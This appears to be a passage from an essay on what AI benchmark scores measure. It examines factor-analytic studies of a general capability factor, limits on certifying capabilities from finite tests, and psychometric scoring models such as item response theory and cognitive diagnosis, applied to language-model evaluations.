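Some claims are about how a system produces its answers. Schlangen's original conclusion was about progress towards a model of competent language use, and a psychologist might want that model to work as people do. For that psychologist, a system that answered every question correctly by a method people don't use would still be the wrong model. A company that needs its invoices added up has no reason to care about the method, as long as the sums are right for every invoice it might receive.

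## Whether capabilities are separate and carry over between tasks

A company can't test a system on every invoice it might receive, so it tests some and assumes that a system that adds those up correctly will handle the rest. People assume much more when they take a score on word problems as evidence of mathematical reasoning. For that inference to work, Schlangen's three assumptions (separability, exhaustivity and transferability) would have to be true. Researchers now have scores for thousands of models on the same benchmarks, so they can check some of what each assumption predicts.

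### What the scores should look like

If mathematical reasoning is separable from knowledge of history, a model can be good at one and bad at the other. Model rankings should then be largely the same across mathematics benchmarks, and differ more between mathematics and history benchmarks. If a mathematics benchmark's ranking matches a history benchmark's as closely as it matches another mathematics benchmark's, that is evidence against separability. It doesn't refute it, because two separate abilities can rise together if the same thing improves both.

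Exhaustivity predicts that two models with equal scores on a pronoun benchmark will do equally well with pronouns in novels and conversations, allowing for whatever else those tasks require. Models that tie on the benchmark but consistently differ on pronouns elsewhere would be evidence against it.

Transferability concerns learning, so the best test is to train a model. If a model learns to resolve pronouns by training on one dataset, its score on another pronoun dataset should rise too. If only the first score rises, the model has learned something specific to that dataset. McCoy and colleagues got mixed results when they gave BERT extra training, which helped with some sentence types left out of that training but not with others. For general-purpose models, researchers mostly have only correlations between finished models' scores. These are weaker evidence, since a model may do well on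 two tasks because its developers trained it for both.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the test for separability to 56 benchmarks, grouped by the concept each is meant to measure. For capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, model rankings correlated as strongly between groups as within them. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly. The usual capability categories thus seem to separate closely related abilities, while some safety categories seem to combine properties that are only weakly related.

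### Working back from correlations to abilities

Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for intelligence tests, uses the correlations between scores to infer the hidden abilities that could have produced them. Suppose researchers give many models three mathematics benchmarks and three reading benchmarks. If the mathematics scores correlate strongly with each other, and so do the reading scores, but mathematics scores barely correlate with reading scores, two hidden abilities would explain the pattern. If all six sets of scores correlate strongly with each other, one would be enough.

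In symbols,

$$x = Lf + e,$$

where $x$ is the list of one model's scores and $f$ is its level on each hidden ability, or factor. $L$ contains the loadings, which give the effect of each factor on each score, and $e$ is whatever is peculiar to a single benchmark, including error. With one factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The analyst looks for a small number of factors that reproduce the observed correlations reasonably well, and then has to decide what the factors are. Nothing in the calculation says whether a factor is an ability at all.

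Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied the method to models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects.

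Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people. The four planned abilities did not appear as separate factors. The model based on them produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers replaced it with one that had a general factor and a smaller factor combining knowledge and reading.

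The individual correlations help explain the failure. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene, was supposed to measure reasoning, so it would be expected to correlate more strongly with other reasoning tests than with reading tests. But it correlated 0.45 with one of the other reasoning tests, a set of elementary mathematics questions, and 0.95 with WinoGrande, which was supposed to measure reading.

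Nine of the 12 tests also came from MMLU, so part of what they share may be the skill at multiple-choice questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in newer models. Ilić and Gignac concede that they used a narrow range of tests, none of which covered spatial ability or short-term memory. They leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models learned in training.

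Later studies mostly find that one factor dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found that a few factors captured most of the structure. The percentages are hard to compare across such studies because they depend on which benchmarks and models the researchers include.

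There is less agreement about which further factors exist. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) points out that their number depends on the analyst's rule for keeping factors as well as on the data. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Burnham found a second component that combined strong programming with poor vision and mathematics, and called it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, in which this profile is common. No theory of human abilities would predict that combination, which probably reflects one company's priorities more than how abilities depend on each other.

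*AGC-Bench* (2026) offers possible evidence that creativity is separable from reasoning. It reports a creativity factor that accounts for 81.5% of the variation across six creative domains in 83 models. After the researchers statistically controlled for each model's level of reasoning, a single factor still accounted for 76.8% of the remaining variation. Because the two percentages are of different totals, they do not show how much of the original factor was reasoning. General knowledge or model size could also explain why the remaining scores were correlated.

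### What else could produce a single factor

In a group of a thousand schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, reading and sprinting scores will correlate strongly because older children are better at both. This correlation doesn't show that reading and sprinting are the same ability. Among children of the same age, it would be much smaller.

Larger language models likewise tend to do better on most tests. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the computing power used in training explains 32% of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. That is a large share for one cause, but most of the variation has other causes.

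Training data could also produce a general factor. Developers use different amounts of broadly similar text, and a model trained on more of the internet probably had more history as well as more mathematics in its training data. Preparing a model for all the well-known benchmarks at once could similarly raise its scores on all of them. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that a general factor can also arise from many small, independent abilities if each test draws on a large sample of them and the samples overlap.

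Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time, since newer models tend to be better at everything. The paper used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted averages of the scores that vary most between models. For 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark. After Krakauer subtracted this trend, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, and the first component accounted for 77% of the remaining variation. The general factor is therefore not only due to newer models being better. It could still come from size, though, because developers release large and small models at the same time.

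Krakauer also looks for specialised abilities underneath the general factor. After removing the first component, Krakauer finds that seven of the ten correlations are negative, and interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. But the method almost guarantees this result. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to the first component, their remainders have to cancel out, which forces their average correlation to about −0.25, close to Krakauer's −0.24. It is more interesting that competition mathematics still correlated clearly and positively with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic problems with programming, although 19 models are too few to conclude much from this.

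### Kearns's attempt to separate size from capability

In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that two groups of researchers each leave out something the other accounts for. Psychologists' factor models allow for error in each benchmark but don't account for model size. When size affects every score, researchers who look for what the scores have in common will find something close to size and label it a capability.

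Computer scientists have long used equations called scaling laws to predict language models' benchmark scores from their size. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues replaced size in these equations with capability scores, which they extracted from benchmark results with principal component analysis. Kearns objects that this method has no error term. It treats all variation in benchmark scores as variation in capability, so a model that loses marks because of an awkward answer format gets a lower capability score. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variation in Ruan and colleagues' data, and Kearns suspects that it too mostly reflected size.

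The thesis combines the two approaches in what Kearns calls the structured capabilities model. For model $j$ with $n_j$ parameters,

$$f_j = w \log n_j + \epsilon_j, \qquad b_j = L f_j + e_j.$$

In the first equation, a model's capabilities $f_j$ depend partly on its size, by amounts $w$, and partly on other things, $\epsilon_j$. In the second, its scores $b_j$ depend on its capabilities and on errors $e_j$ specific to particular tests. Size can therefore affect a score only through a capability. Accuracy tends to start at the level of guessing, climb as models get larger, and flatten out near 100%, so Kearns first transforms the scores to turn this S-shaped curve into a straight line.

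Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks include detecting sarcasm, recognising a shape from drawing code and tracking objects as people swap them. The average correlation between the parts was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size would predict, so size accounts for only part of the correlation.

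An ordinary factor model, with untransformed scores and no term for model size, produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests share. Size explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor. In the structured capabilities model, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns associates the first with simple counting and parsing, the second with reasoning steps and a feel for meaning, and the third with keeping track of a situation over many steps. Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor, like the one Ilić and Gignac found, is best explained as a stand-in for size.

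One of Kearns's own comparisons undermines this conclusion. A version with the transformed scores but no term for size produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size hardly changed the split. The three factors also still depend on size, which explains between 38% and 55% of the differences between models on each factor.

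Adding size improved the model on two standard criteria that weigh fit against the number of parameters, but the version without it scored slightly better on absolute fit. Kearns also tested prediction by hiding each of the 19 parts in turn, estimating each model's capabilities from the other 18, and predicting how the top fifth of models would score on the hidden part. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured capabilities model, 1.473 for the principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model predicted best on 12 of the 19 parts, but its average advantage over the components was not statistically significant ($p = 0.637$), and about 70% of it came from a single part.

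The large gap between these methods and size alone is better evidence. A model's results on other tasks predict its score on a new one much better than its size does, so something beyond size carries over between these tasks, which is roughly what transferability requires of a general-purpose model. But it need not be a capability, because all 19 parts are multiple-choice and a model that handles that format well would score higher on all of them.

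### A factor that depends on size can still be real

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used the same leaderboard and came to a different conclusion. They compared six possible structures for the answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, and preferred one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor depends strongly on model size, but it stayed stable when they repeated the analysis on different samples of questions. They consider it real.

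The disagreement is partly about words. Age explains much of the difference in reading between a 5-year-old and a 15-year-old, yet reading is a real ability. Similarly, size can raise a model's scores only by changing something in the model that helps it answer. It could improve one broad ability or dozens of narrow ones, and all the scores would rise together either way. Correlations across finished models cannot distinguish between these two cases, so Kearns's evidence does not show that the general factor is illusory, nor does Hardy and colleagues' evidence show that it is a single ability.

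Differences in training are more useful, because training may improve one ability and not another. Hardy and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of instruction following. They scored lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of informal, or "soft", reasoning, though this effect was much less stable. If this effect is real, the two abilities are separable to some degree, since the same training would help one and harm the other. But the evidence is observational, since the people who tuned the models chose which ones to tune and how.

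They also report that larger models gained extra points on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, but hardly any on the factors for two reasoning benchmarks. They take this as a sign that greater size improves knowledge more than complex reasoning. That conclusion may go too far, because the factor for a reasoning benchmark contains only what remains after they remove everything the benchmark shares with the other five, and most of a model's reasoning may be in the shared part.

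### When a harder test replaces an easy one

The general factor also makes it harder to interpret scores on new benchmarks. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) describes a cycle in which models eventually score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them, researchers replace it with a harder one, and scores fall. If the old benchmark had tested the whole capability, a model that had mastered it should also have done well on the new one, except where the new one made additional demands.

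*Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a paper by Paul for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, separates two claims that people base on the same score. Claiming that one model is better than another requires only a reliable ranking, while claiming that a model has a capability requires its success to extend beyond questions like those in the benchmark. Paul predicts that rewording the questions will preserve the rankings, but that changing the questions' structure will make scores fall sharply.

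The rewording result is clear. Across 264,761 paraphrased questions, the agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, stayed above 0.9, which means that at least 95% of pairs of models kept their order. A perfect score could still hide a difference, since two models that both scored 100% differed about fortyfold in how sensitive they were to paraphrase. For the structural changes, Paul compares two benchmarks with their successors:

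| Original and successor | Score on the original | Score on the successor |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | 84.6% | 0.37% |
| SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro | 93.9% | 77.8% |

A fall like this is ambiguous in the same way as the scrambled-alphabet results, because the new test may remove a shortcut, add a demand or do both. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to discover by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. This adds the demands of exploring, remembering earlier moves and planning ahead. Somebody who thinks of intelligence as coping with the unfamiliar will say that both tests measure it and that ARC-AGI-3 shows how little of it ARC-AGI-2 measured. But anyone who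 thinks ARC-AGI-2 measures the ability to infer a rule from examples can accept the 0.37% and still say that the models have that ability.

The two SWE-bench tests look more alike. Both require a model to repair or extend real software, though the changes in SWE-bench Pro are longer and more complicated. The rankings also stayed the same, but this is weak evidence that the tests measure the same capability, because many benchmarks rank models in similar orders. If knowledge and reasoning benchmarks agree as closely as two reasoning benchmarks do, agreement between two programming benchmarks is little evidence of a capability specific to programming.

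According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page "SWE-bench Verified", OpenAI said in February 2026 that the original benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. To pass such a test, a model has to match details that the problem never specified, which is easier if it remembers the original solution, so some of the 93.9% may come from memory. The 16-point difference could come from harder problems, fewer remembered solutions or a change in the quality of the tests, and only the first concerns how far the models' programming ability extends.

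In *Measuring the Ruler*, Schmon suggests that researchers should validate a benchmark together with the system being tested, because the same score can support different conclusions about systems with different training. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 would be good evidence of rule-finding in a model that had not been trained on such puzzles, but weaker evidence in one whose developers had generated thousands of them for training.

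Designers could make a fall in scores easier to interpret by changing one thing at a time. For example, they could add two games between the two ARC-AGI benchmarks: first a game whose rules the model can read in advance, then one with the same rules, which the model has to discover through exploration. If scores collapsed only at the second game, the need to discover the rules would be the likely cause.

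### What finitely many tests can certify

A capability usually covers far more cases than a benchmark can test. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) work out mathematically when results on a limited number of items justify a conclusion about the whole capability. They define a capability relative to a family of tasks, such as all sums of two whole numbers, and assume that the tester can only ask questions and see how well the model answers.

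A model's average performance is easy to estimate without a theory of the capability. If the tester draws items at random from the cases that matter, a thousand are enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence, whatever goes on inside the model.

Things get harder when the model has to work in several environments, such as hospitals, courts and schools. Wu and colleagues prove that if the environments have nothing in common, the tester can do little better than test each one separately. To estimate the error rate to within $\varepsilon$ in each of $m$ environments, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to $m/\varepsilon^2$. If the environments overlap, the same items can serve for several of them with different weights, and the number needed grows roughly as

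$$\frac{(1+V)\log m}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $V$ measures how far the environments differ from a common mixture. With strong overlap, going from ten environments to a hundred only about doubles the work. The overlap has to be in the items themselves. A tester cannot get this saving by arguing that two environments require the same capability, unless there is also evidence that a model which succeeds in one will succeed in the other.

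For claims that a model follows a rule without exception, the result is mostly negative. Suppose the model has to add two numbers that are each below about a million. There are roughly a trillion such pairs. One model adds all of them correctly, and another gets a single pair wrong. Even after 275 billion different tests, the chance of having hit the faulty pair is only one in four. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this for models whose internal complexity has a known limit. If there are $2^n$ possible inputs, no method can reliably estimate the number of errors to within $M$ using $T$ tests when

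$$T(2M+1) \leq 2^{n-2}.$$

The proof compares a perfect model with one that fails on a hidden block of $2M+1$ neighbouring inputs. Most sets of $T$ tests miss the block, and the two models then look identical.

They also give an exception. A parity function takes a string of ones and zeros and returns whether the number of ones at certain fixed positions is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all possible strings. If a tester knows that a model computes some parity function, testing it on 20 random strings will reveal whether it is the wrong one with a probability of more than 99.999%. A few tests are enough because the tester already knows what kinds of mistake the model could make. Mancoridis and colleagues gave the same reason why a short exam can show that a person understands haiku.

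Nobody has an account of the mistakes language models can make that is comparable to the one for parity functions. Looking inside a model might supply one, but Wu and colleagues also leave out testers who can do that. Without such an account, the company with the invoices can still get a good estimate of how often its system is wrong by sampling a thousand of them, as long as next year's invoices resemble this year's. To conclude that every sum will be right, it would need reason to believe that any fault in the system's addition would cause mistakes often enough to be caught.

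## What a scoring rule assumes about ability

A company that checks a thousand invoices can count them equally because it only wants to know how often its system is wrong. Most benchmark scores are also plain averages, but people read them as measures of ability, which requires some idea of how an ability leads to right answers. Jo and Wilson compare several such ideas from educational and psychological testing, including the one behind a plain average.

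### Averages and true scores

Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, treats a score as the sum of two parts:

$$X = T + E$$

$X$ is the score a test-taker gets, $T$ is the true score, and $E$ is random error. The errors average to zero and are unrelated to the true score, so the test-taker's average score over many equivalent tests would approach $T$. In this theory, ability is just the score the test-taker would get on average.

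According to Jo and Wilson, nearly all current AI benchmarks rely on this theory, and averaging treats every question as equally informative about a capability. A correct answer earns the same mark whether almost every model can answer the question or only the best one can.

Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) point out in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* that, in classical test theory, a test would have a true score even if each item measured something completely different. Psychologists usually define the true score as the expected score, so the errors average zero by definition. Someone who says only that Claude Fable 5.2 answered 74.2% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam correctly therefore assumes hardly anything about its abilities. Ranking models by ability based on their scores requires assuming that a model with more right answers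 has more of the ability, and that two models with equal scores have the same amount.

### Ability as a hidden quantity

Item response theory takes ability to be a hidden quantity, $\theta$, that affects the chance of success on every item. In its two-parameter version, the chance of getting item $i$ right is

$$P(X_i = 1 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}}$$

The difficulty $b_i$ is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering item $i$ correctly. The discrimination $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates test-takers above that point from those below it. For an item of difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, raising ability from −1 to +1 raises the chance of success from 38% to 62%. With a discrimination of 2, the chance rises from 12% to 88%. The units of ability are arbitrary, and analysts usually give the average test-taker an ability of 0. The one-parameter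 model, or Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination.

Suppose a test has four items of difficulty 0. Two are weak, with a discrimination of 0.5, and two are strong, with a discrimination of 2. Model A gets only the weak items right, and model B gets only the strong ones right. Model C gets both weak items and one strong item right.

| Model | Share of items right | Ability, one-parameter | Ability, two-parameter |
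|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | −0.86 |
| B | 50% | 0 | +0.86 |
| C | 75% | +1.10 | +0.24 |

The two-parameter estimates come from weighting each right answer by the item's discrimination. Model A earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 point out of a possible 5, and model B earns 4. The most likely ability is the one at which a model would be expected to earn exactly the points it did earn. For model A, this means solving

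$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5\theta}} + \frac{4}{1+e^{-2\theta}} = 1,$$

which gives $\theta \approx -0.86$. Model B is the mirror image. Failing both strong items counts heavily against model A, because a model with an ability of −1 is about twenty times as likely to produce its answers as one with an ability of +1. Models B and C even change places, since C has more right answers but earns only 3 points.

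Four items are too few to support much of a conclusion. The estimates for A and B each have a standard error of about 0.9, and an analyst who first assumes that most models are near 0, as Jo and Wilson do, would get about −0.5 and +0.5 instead. But the weights determine the direction of the difference, and a longer test with the same pattern would make that direction more certain.

Whether the weighted score is better depends on what the weights reflect. Analysts estimate an item's discrimination from how strongly success on it correlates with success on the rest of the test. If most items depend on skill at answering multiple-choice questions, the items that depend on it most will tend to get the highest weights. Weighting therefore gives a purer measure of whatever the test mostly measures, which may not be what its designers intended to measure.

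### When the number of right answers is enough

A and B tie under the one-parameter model because the number of right answers then contains all the information the answers give about ability, so it makes no difference which items a test-taker got right. Sijtsma and colleagues report that the psychometrician Gerhard Fischer also proved a kind of converse. The one-parameter model follows if the total contains all the information about ability and three other assumptions hold: a single ability lies behind the answers, the chance of success on each item rises smoothly with that ability, and the answers are otherwise independent. Evaluators who believe all this about a benchmark have in effect adopted the Rasch model.

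Someone who only wants to rank models can assume less. If there is one ability, answers are independent once ability is known, and more ability never lowers the chance of success on any item, then test-takers with higher totals have more ability on average. B can come out ahead of C, as in the table, even if models with three right answers have more ability on average than models with two.

Sijtsma and colleagues simulated test-takers whose true ability they knew, and compared the total score with an estimate from item response theory. In many cases the total tracked true ability slightly better, and its advantage was often large when the estimate relied on the wrong formula. An evaluator with few models and uncertain item parameters may therefore do better to average the item scores, even if some items are more informative than others.

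### Ability as a list of skills

Cognitive diagnosis models replace the single quantity with a list of skills, each of which a test-taker either has or lacks. A table, the Q-matrix, records which skills each item needs. Working out 3 + 4 − 1, for example, takes addition and subtraction. The chance that test-taker $j$ gets item $i$ right is

$$P(X_{ij} = 1) = \begin{cases} 1 - s_i & \text{if } \eta_{ij} = 1 \\ g_i & \text{if } \eta_{ij} = 0 \end{cases}$$

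where $\eta_{ij}$ is 1 if the test-taker has the skills the item needs. The slip rate $s_i$ is the chance of getting the item wrong despite having them, and the guess rate $g_i$ is the chance of getting it right without them, by luck or through a shortcut.

The designer also has to decide how skills combine. The DINA version requires every skill listed for an item, while the DINO version requires only one of them, which suits problems with several possible solutions. Suppose a problem lists algebra and geometry, with a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%. An AI model with only the algebra skill would solve it 20% of the time under DINA and 90% of the time under DINO.

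A Bayesian network of skills adds links between the skills, so that having one can depend on having another. If $S$ is the whole list of skills and $X$ the observed answers, then

$$P(S \mid X) \propto \prod_k P(S_k \mid \text{prerequisites of } S_k) \prod_i P(X_i \mid S)$$

The first product measures how plausible a combination of skills is before the test, and the second measures how well that combination explains the answers. If subtraction depends on addition, a correct subtraction answer is also evidence that the test-taker can add, even if the test has no addition items. Ability is now modeled as a set of skills and the dependencies between them, which the designer has to specify.

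Filling in the Q-matrix is hard for a benchmark with thousands of items. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 2,765 models to 903 competition mathematics problems. They grouped the problems into 28 skills by the similarity of their texts and solutions, and used the models' answers to revise the assignments. Twenty-eight skills allow about 268 million combinations of strengths and weaknesses. Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, had a language model name the skills that 9,523 items require and merged the resulting 13,276 names into 100 skills. Three human annotators checked 780 of the assignments and rejected about one in six by majority vote.

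Arda and colleagues then compared their 100-skill model with the two-parameter model, which assumes a single ability. The two-parameter model predicted individual answers better, with 78.8% accuracy against the skill model's 75.6%. The comparison was not quite fair, because the two-parameter model fitted a difficulty and a discrimination to every item, while the skill model had to infer them from the item's text. The skill model was better at choosing which of 3,811 models should answer a new question. Its choices were right 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the two-parameter model, which chooses the same model for every question. The best model evidently depends on the question, as a list of skills would predict. But the gain is modest, and another way of dividing up the questions might have done as well.

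Jo and Wilson mention another theory, which uses response times. A slow answer can show that a person found a question hard, but a language model may be slow only because the server is busy. They suggest recording how much computation a model uses on each item, now that some models can adjust how long they reason.

### Errors that depend on the wording

All these theories treat errors as random once a test-taker's ability is known. A pupil who misreads one question is no more likely to misread the next. Jo and Wilson think this is a reasonable assumption for people but false for current AI systems, whose answers can depend on how a question is phrased, how the software samples words, and what came earlier in the conversation. They add these influences to the classical formula:

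$$X_i = T_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + E_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the wording of item $i$, $h$ stands for settings such as sampling randomness, and $c$ is the context. The functions $s$, $r$ and $g$ give how much these raise or lower the score.

Asking more questions reduces random error but not these shifts. Suppose a model's score drops by ten points when questions end with a certain instruction, and the designers end every question with it. Adding another 50,000 questions would not restore the ten points. Another model might handle the instruction well and rank higher without having more of the ability.

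To recover the true score, Jo and Wilson assume that the effect of wording averages out to zero over all the natural ways of phrasing a question. But a benchmark usually contains only one phrasing of each question, and the same few people write them all, so the effects may well push the score in one direction. Testing several phrasings could reduce this bias, but it could also increase it for a particular model, even if the new phrasings are, as a group, closer to natural ones. Jo and Wilson offer a proof that the bias falls under that condition, but greater closeness only lowers the limit on how large the bias can be.

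Someone also has to decide which phrasings are natural. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' writing, treats the choice of which prompts to allow as a substantive decision rather than a technical one. A designer who includes questions with spelling mistakes, for example, counts tolerance of such mistakes as part of the ability.

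Some of the variation in scores between differently worded instructions may come from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across these versions when it was scored by the probabilities it gave the answer options. When a second language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92, but on the harder science questions of GPQA it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

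Individual answers varied more than the averages did. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 GPQA questions and found that only 52% of the questions had the same result under all 12 versions of the prompt. The model's overall accuracy hardly moved, so the changes in individual results must have largely cancelled out. This supports averaging, which needs errors to cancel, but it is a problem for theories that rely on which items a model got right, unless the evaluator tests each item several times. The study varied only the instructions and the format, so rewording the questions themselves might have larger effects, although Paul's results suggest that rankings mostly stay the same then too.

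### Jo and Wilson's experiment

To see how much the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with one to seven billion parameters, on eight tasks. Four came from LMEntry, a benchmark of very simple language tasks such as deciding which of two words has more letters. The others came from BIG-Bench Hard and involved judging causes, recommending films, checking logical arguments and spotting sarcasm. Each question had 20 phrasings, and the researchers also shuffled any answer options.

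The original wording gave accuracies up to 15 points away from the average over all phrasings, and the direction depended on the model. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored below its average with the original wording, while one Qwen and one Gemma model scored above theirs. On the causal task, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than the largest one with the original wording, but lower when accuracy was averaged over phrasings. A smaller test with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini found differences of up to about eight points on film recommendation and somewhat larger ones on GPQA.

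Jo and Wilson also report that results on individual questions varied by between 10 and 50 points around their average, and they attribute this variation to phrasing. That figure is less convincing because they seem to have asked each phrasing only once, with a good deal of randomness in the sampling. A model that ignored the wording and answered yes or no at random would also vary by 50 points.

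Jo and Wilson then applied the four theories to the answers. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. Item response theory often separated models that accuracy could not, and it needed fewer questions because each new one was selected to be as informative as possible about the model being tested. Equal accuracy did not always give equal ability estimates. The middle-sized Qwen model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category, but got a higher ability estimate for the category task. Jo and Wilson attribute the difference to harder category questions. If they fitted each task separately, however, the difference could instead reflect how far Qwen was ahead of the other models on each task, because an ability of 0 would then mean the average of the seven models on that task.

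Of the two skill-based theories, the Bayesian network gave the AI models a markedly higher score for social reasoning than the cognitive diagnosis model did. The AI models had done badly at recommending films, which the cognitive diagnosis model could explain only by poor social reasoning. The network also included world knowledge as a skill. Poor world knowledge could account for much of the failure, so the AI models' better results on sarcasm counted for more. Whether someone concludes that these AI models have little social skill therefore depends on whether they think film recommendation tests social skill or knowledge of films. The extra skill probably accounts for most of the difference in scores. Jo and Wilson could have shown how much the links between skills contributed by adding world knowledge to the cognitive diagnosis model as well.

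A study of this size can show that the same answers support different conclusions, because one clear case is enough. It cannot show how often that happens with current systems or which theory is right, since the researchers had no independent measure of the models' social reasoning. The item parameters are also shaky because each item's difficulty and discrimination rest on the results of only seven models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even tens or hundreds of models can give much less precise parameters than the large samples used in human testing.

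### Checking the assumptions on real benchmarks

In a larger, later study, *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether stronger models do better on each item, as both versions of item response theory require. They collected 20 answers to every question from six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they ordered the models from lowest to highest average accuracy and flagged items on which success rates fell along that order by more than chance could easily explain. They repeated this with six Qwen2.5 models and six models from mixed families. If stronger models were never worse on any item, the test should flag at most about 5% of items.

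| Items flagged (%) | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3 | 48.2 | 57.6 |
| MMLU | 31.8 | 26.8 | 31.0 |
| TriviaQA | 25.3 | 25.8 | 37.0 |
| PopQA | 20.0 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| GSM8K | 8.9 | 3.8 | 28.1 |
| MATH | 8.2 | 4.3 | 7.3 |

Some flagged items have the wrong reference answer. One GSM8K question asks how many reports Vince staples between 8 a.m. and 11 p.m., at 30 reports every 15 minutes. The correct answer is 1,800, which the three largest Qwen3 models gave every time. The benchmark's reference answer is 360, as if Vince had stopped at 11 a.m., and the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave that answer in 19 of its 20 attempts. But Hu and colleagues stress that a flag is only a reason to look at the item. A strong model may get one fact wrong that a weaker model gets right, and with six models, one such case can be enough for a flag.

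Half of GPQA's items are flagged, yet the average scores of the Qwen3 models rise steadily with size, from 29% for the smallest to 58% for the largest. Sijtsma and colleagues cite a result by William Stout that helps explain this. On a long test, the total score orders test-takers correctly as long as the average chance of success across all the items rises with ability, even if it doesn't rise on some individual items. The flagged items are a bigger problem for a method that weights items individually, because the two-parameter model cannot represent a question that better models are more likely to fail.

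Independence fails badly in some cases. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. Its Web of Lies task asks whether a person in a short logic puzzle is telling the truth. A model named BgGPT got all 122 items with the answer "yes" right and all 128 with the answer "no" wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Each behaved as if it gave the same answer every time, so a single result would have been enough to predict the other 249. Yet their accuracies, 49% and 51%, look like those of two models that know the answer to some puzzles and not others.

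Luo and colleagues then added a term to the one-parameter model for each language model's tendency to do better when a particular answer is correct. A small Phi model and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave nearly the same number of right answers, 3,253 and 3,239, but on 2,158 items only one of the two was right. Phi ranked 396th and DeepSeek 344th when their scores included this tendency, but 814th and 97th when the scores excluded it.

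The adjusted ranking is not necessarily an improvement, even though it better fits most people's expectation that the larger model is far ahead. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues evaluated 17 other models by the letter of the option each model preferred, and again by the full text of the options. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. Adjusting for the models' preferences for particular letters lowered the correlation to 0.88. Neither ranking is known to be right. To choose between the scores, an evaluator would need evidence from outside the benchmark, such as how well the models do the work people want them for.

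## The case for measuring progress without a theory

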